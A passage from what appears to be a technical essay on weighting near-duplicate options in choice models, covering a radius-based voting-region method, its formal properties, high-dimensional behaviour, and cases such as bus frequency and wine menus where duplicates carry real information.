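V is the volume of the voting region, and N(z) is the number of options within r of z. On a line with a car at 0 and buses at 5 and 6, a radius of 1 gives the car 2 units of votes and each bus 1.5, so the car's weight is 40%. The car's weight is 44% with a radius of 2, and a third with a very small or very large radius, so the radius has the same role as the bandwidth in LESS.

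The weights in effect follow Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, with points in space as the attributes. You get the same probabilities by drawing a point at random from the voting region and then drawing one of the options near it. Used as choice probabilities, the weights therefore satisfy regularity, which LESS can violate. Regularity is guaranteed only when the options have equal rewards, because multiplying the weights by exp(r(i)) would bring back the problem that path-size logit has with closed roads.

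Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the method meets all five conditions for ordinary straight-line distance, where locality applies to options more than 2r away. It can fail to meet them if the analyst measures distance by adding up the differences in each feature. For example, options at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are all one unit apart by that measure, so symmetry requires equal weights. But with a radius of 1, the method gives the first two 35% each and the third 29%.

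In spaces with many dimensions, near-copies can count almost as two separate options. Suppose two options are a tenth of the radius apart. On a line, 95% of the points within the radius of one are also within the radius of the other. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, which is common for text embeddings, only about 11% are. Continuity still holds, but the options have to be much closer together before they share a weight. The radius therefore has to suit the space, just as embeddings need centring before their similarities mean much.

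### When similar options should count separately

Merging near-copies can also remove information. Ten identical buses an hour are more useful than one, because the average wait falls from 30 minutes to 3 if the buses are evenly spaced and passengers arrive at random. They aren't duplicates to someone who wants to leave now. Similarly, many good paths on one side of an obstacle aren't duplicates to someone with an unsteady hand, because a small slip still leaves them on a good path.

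A chooser can also learn something about the quality of the options from how many there are. In another of Sen's examples that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The extra option changes the odds between tea and staying at home because it reveals something about the host. A diner who sees forty red wines and two whites on a menu may likewise conclude that the restaurant knows more about red wine. If the diner then chooses red more often, the reason may be this conclusion rather than each label receiving its own share of the probability.

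Copies can also reflect what matters to the people who supplied them. If most of customers' questions to a company are about billing, a benchmark for its chatbot might reasonably contain many similar billing questions. Weights that resist copies would give those questions less influence, even though their number reflects real demand. The case for such weights is stronger when the number of copies is arbitrary, as when a planner's algorithm keeps generating paths on one side of an obstacle, or when someone has added copies to change the result.

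Even when the number of options matters, the Boltzmann model is unlikely to weight it correctly. Its bonus for ten buses is the same whether passengers hate waiting or don't mind it. An analyst can instead merge the buses into one option, add waiting time to the reward, and estimate from people's choices how much a shorter wait is worth.
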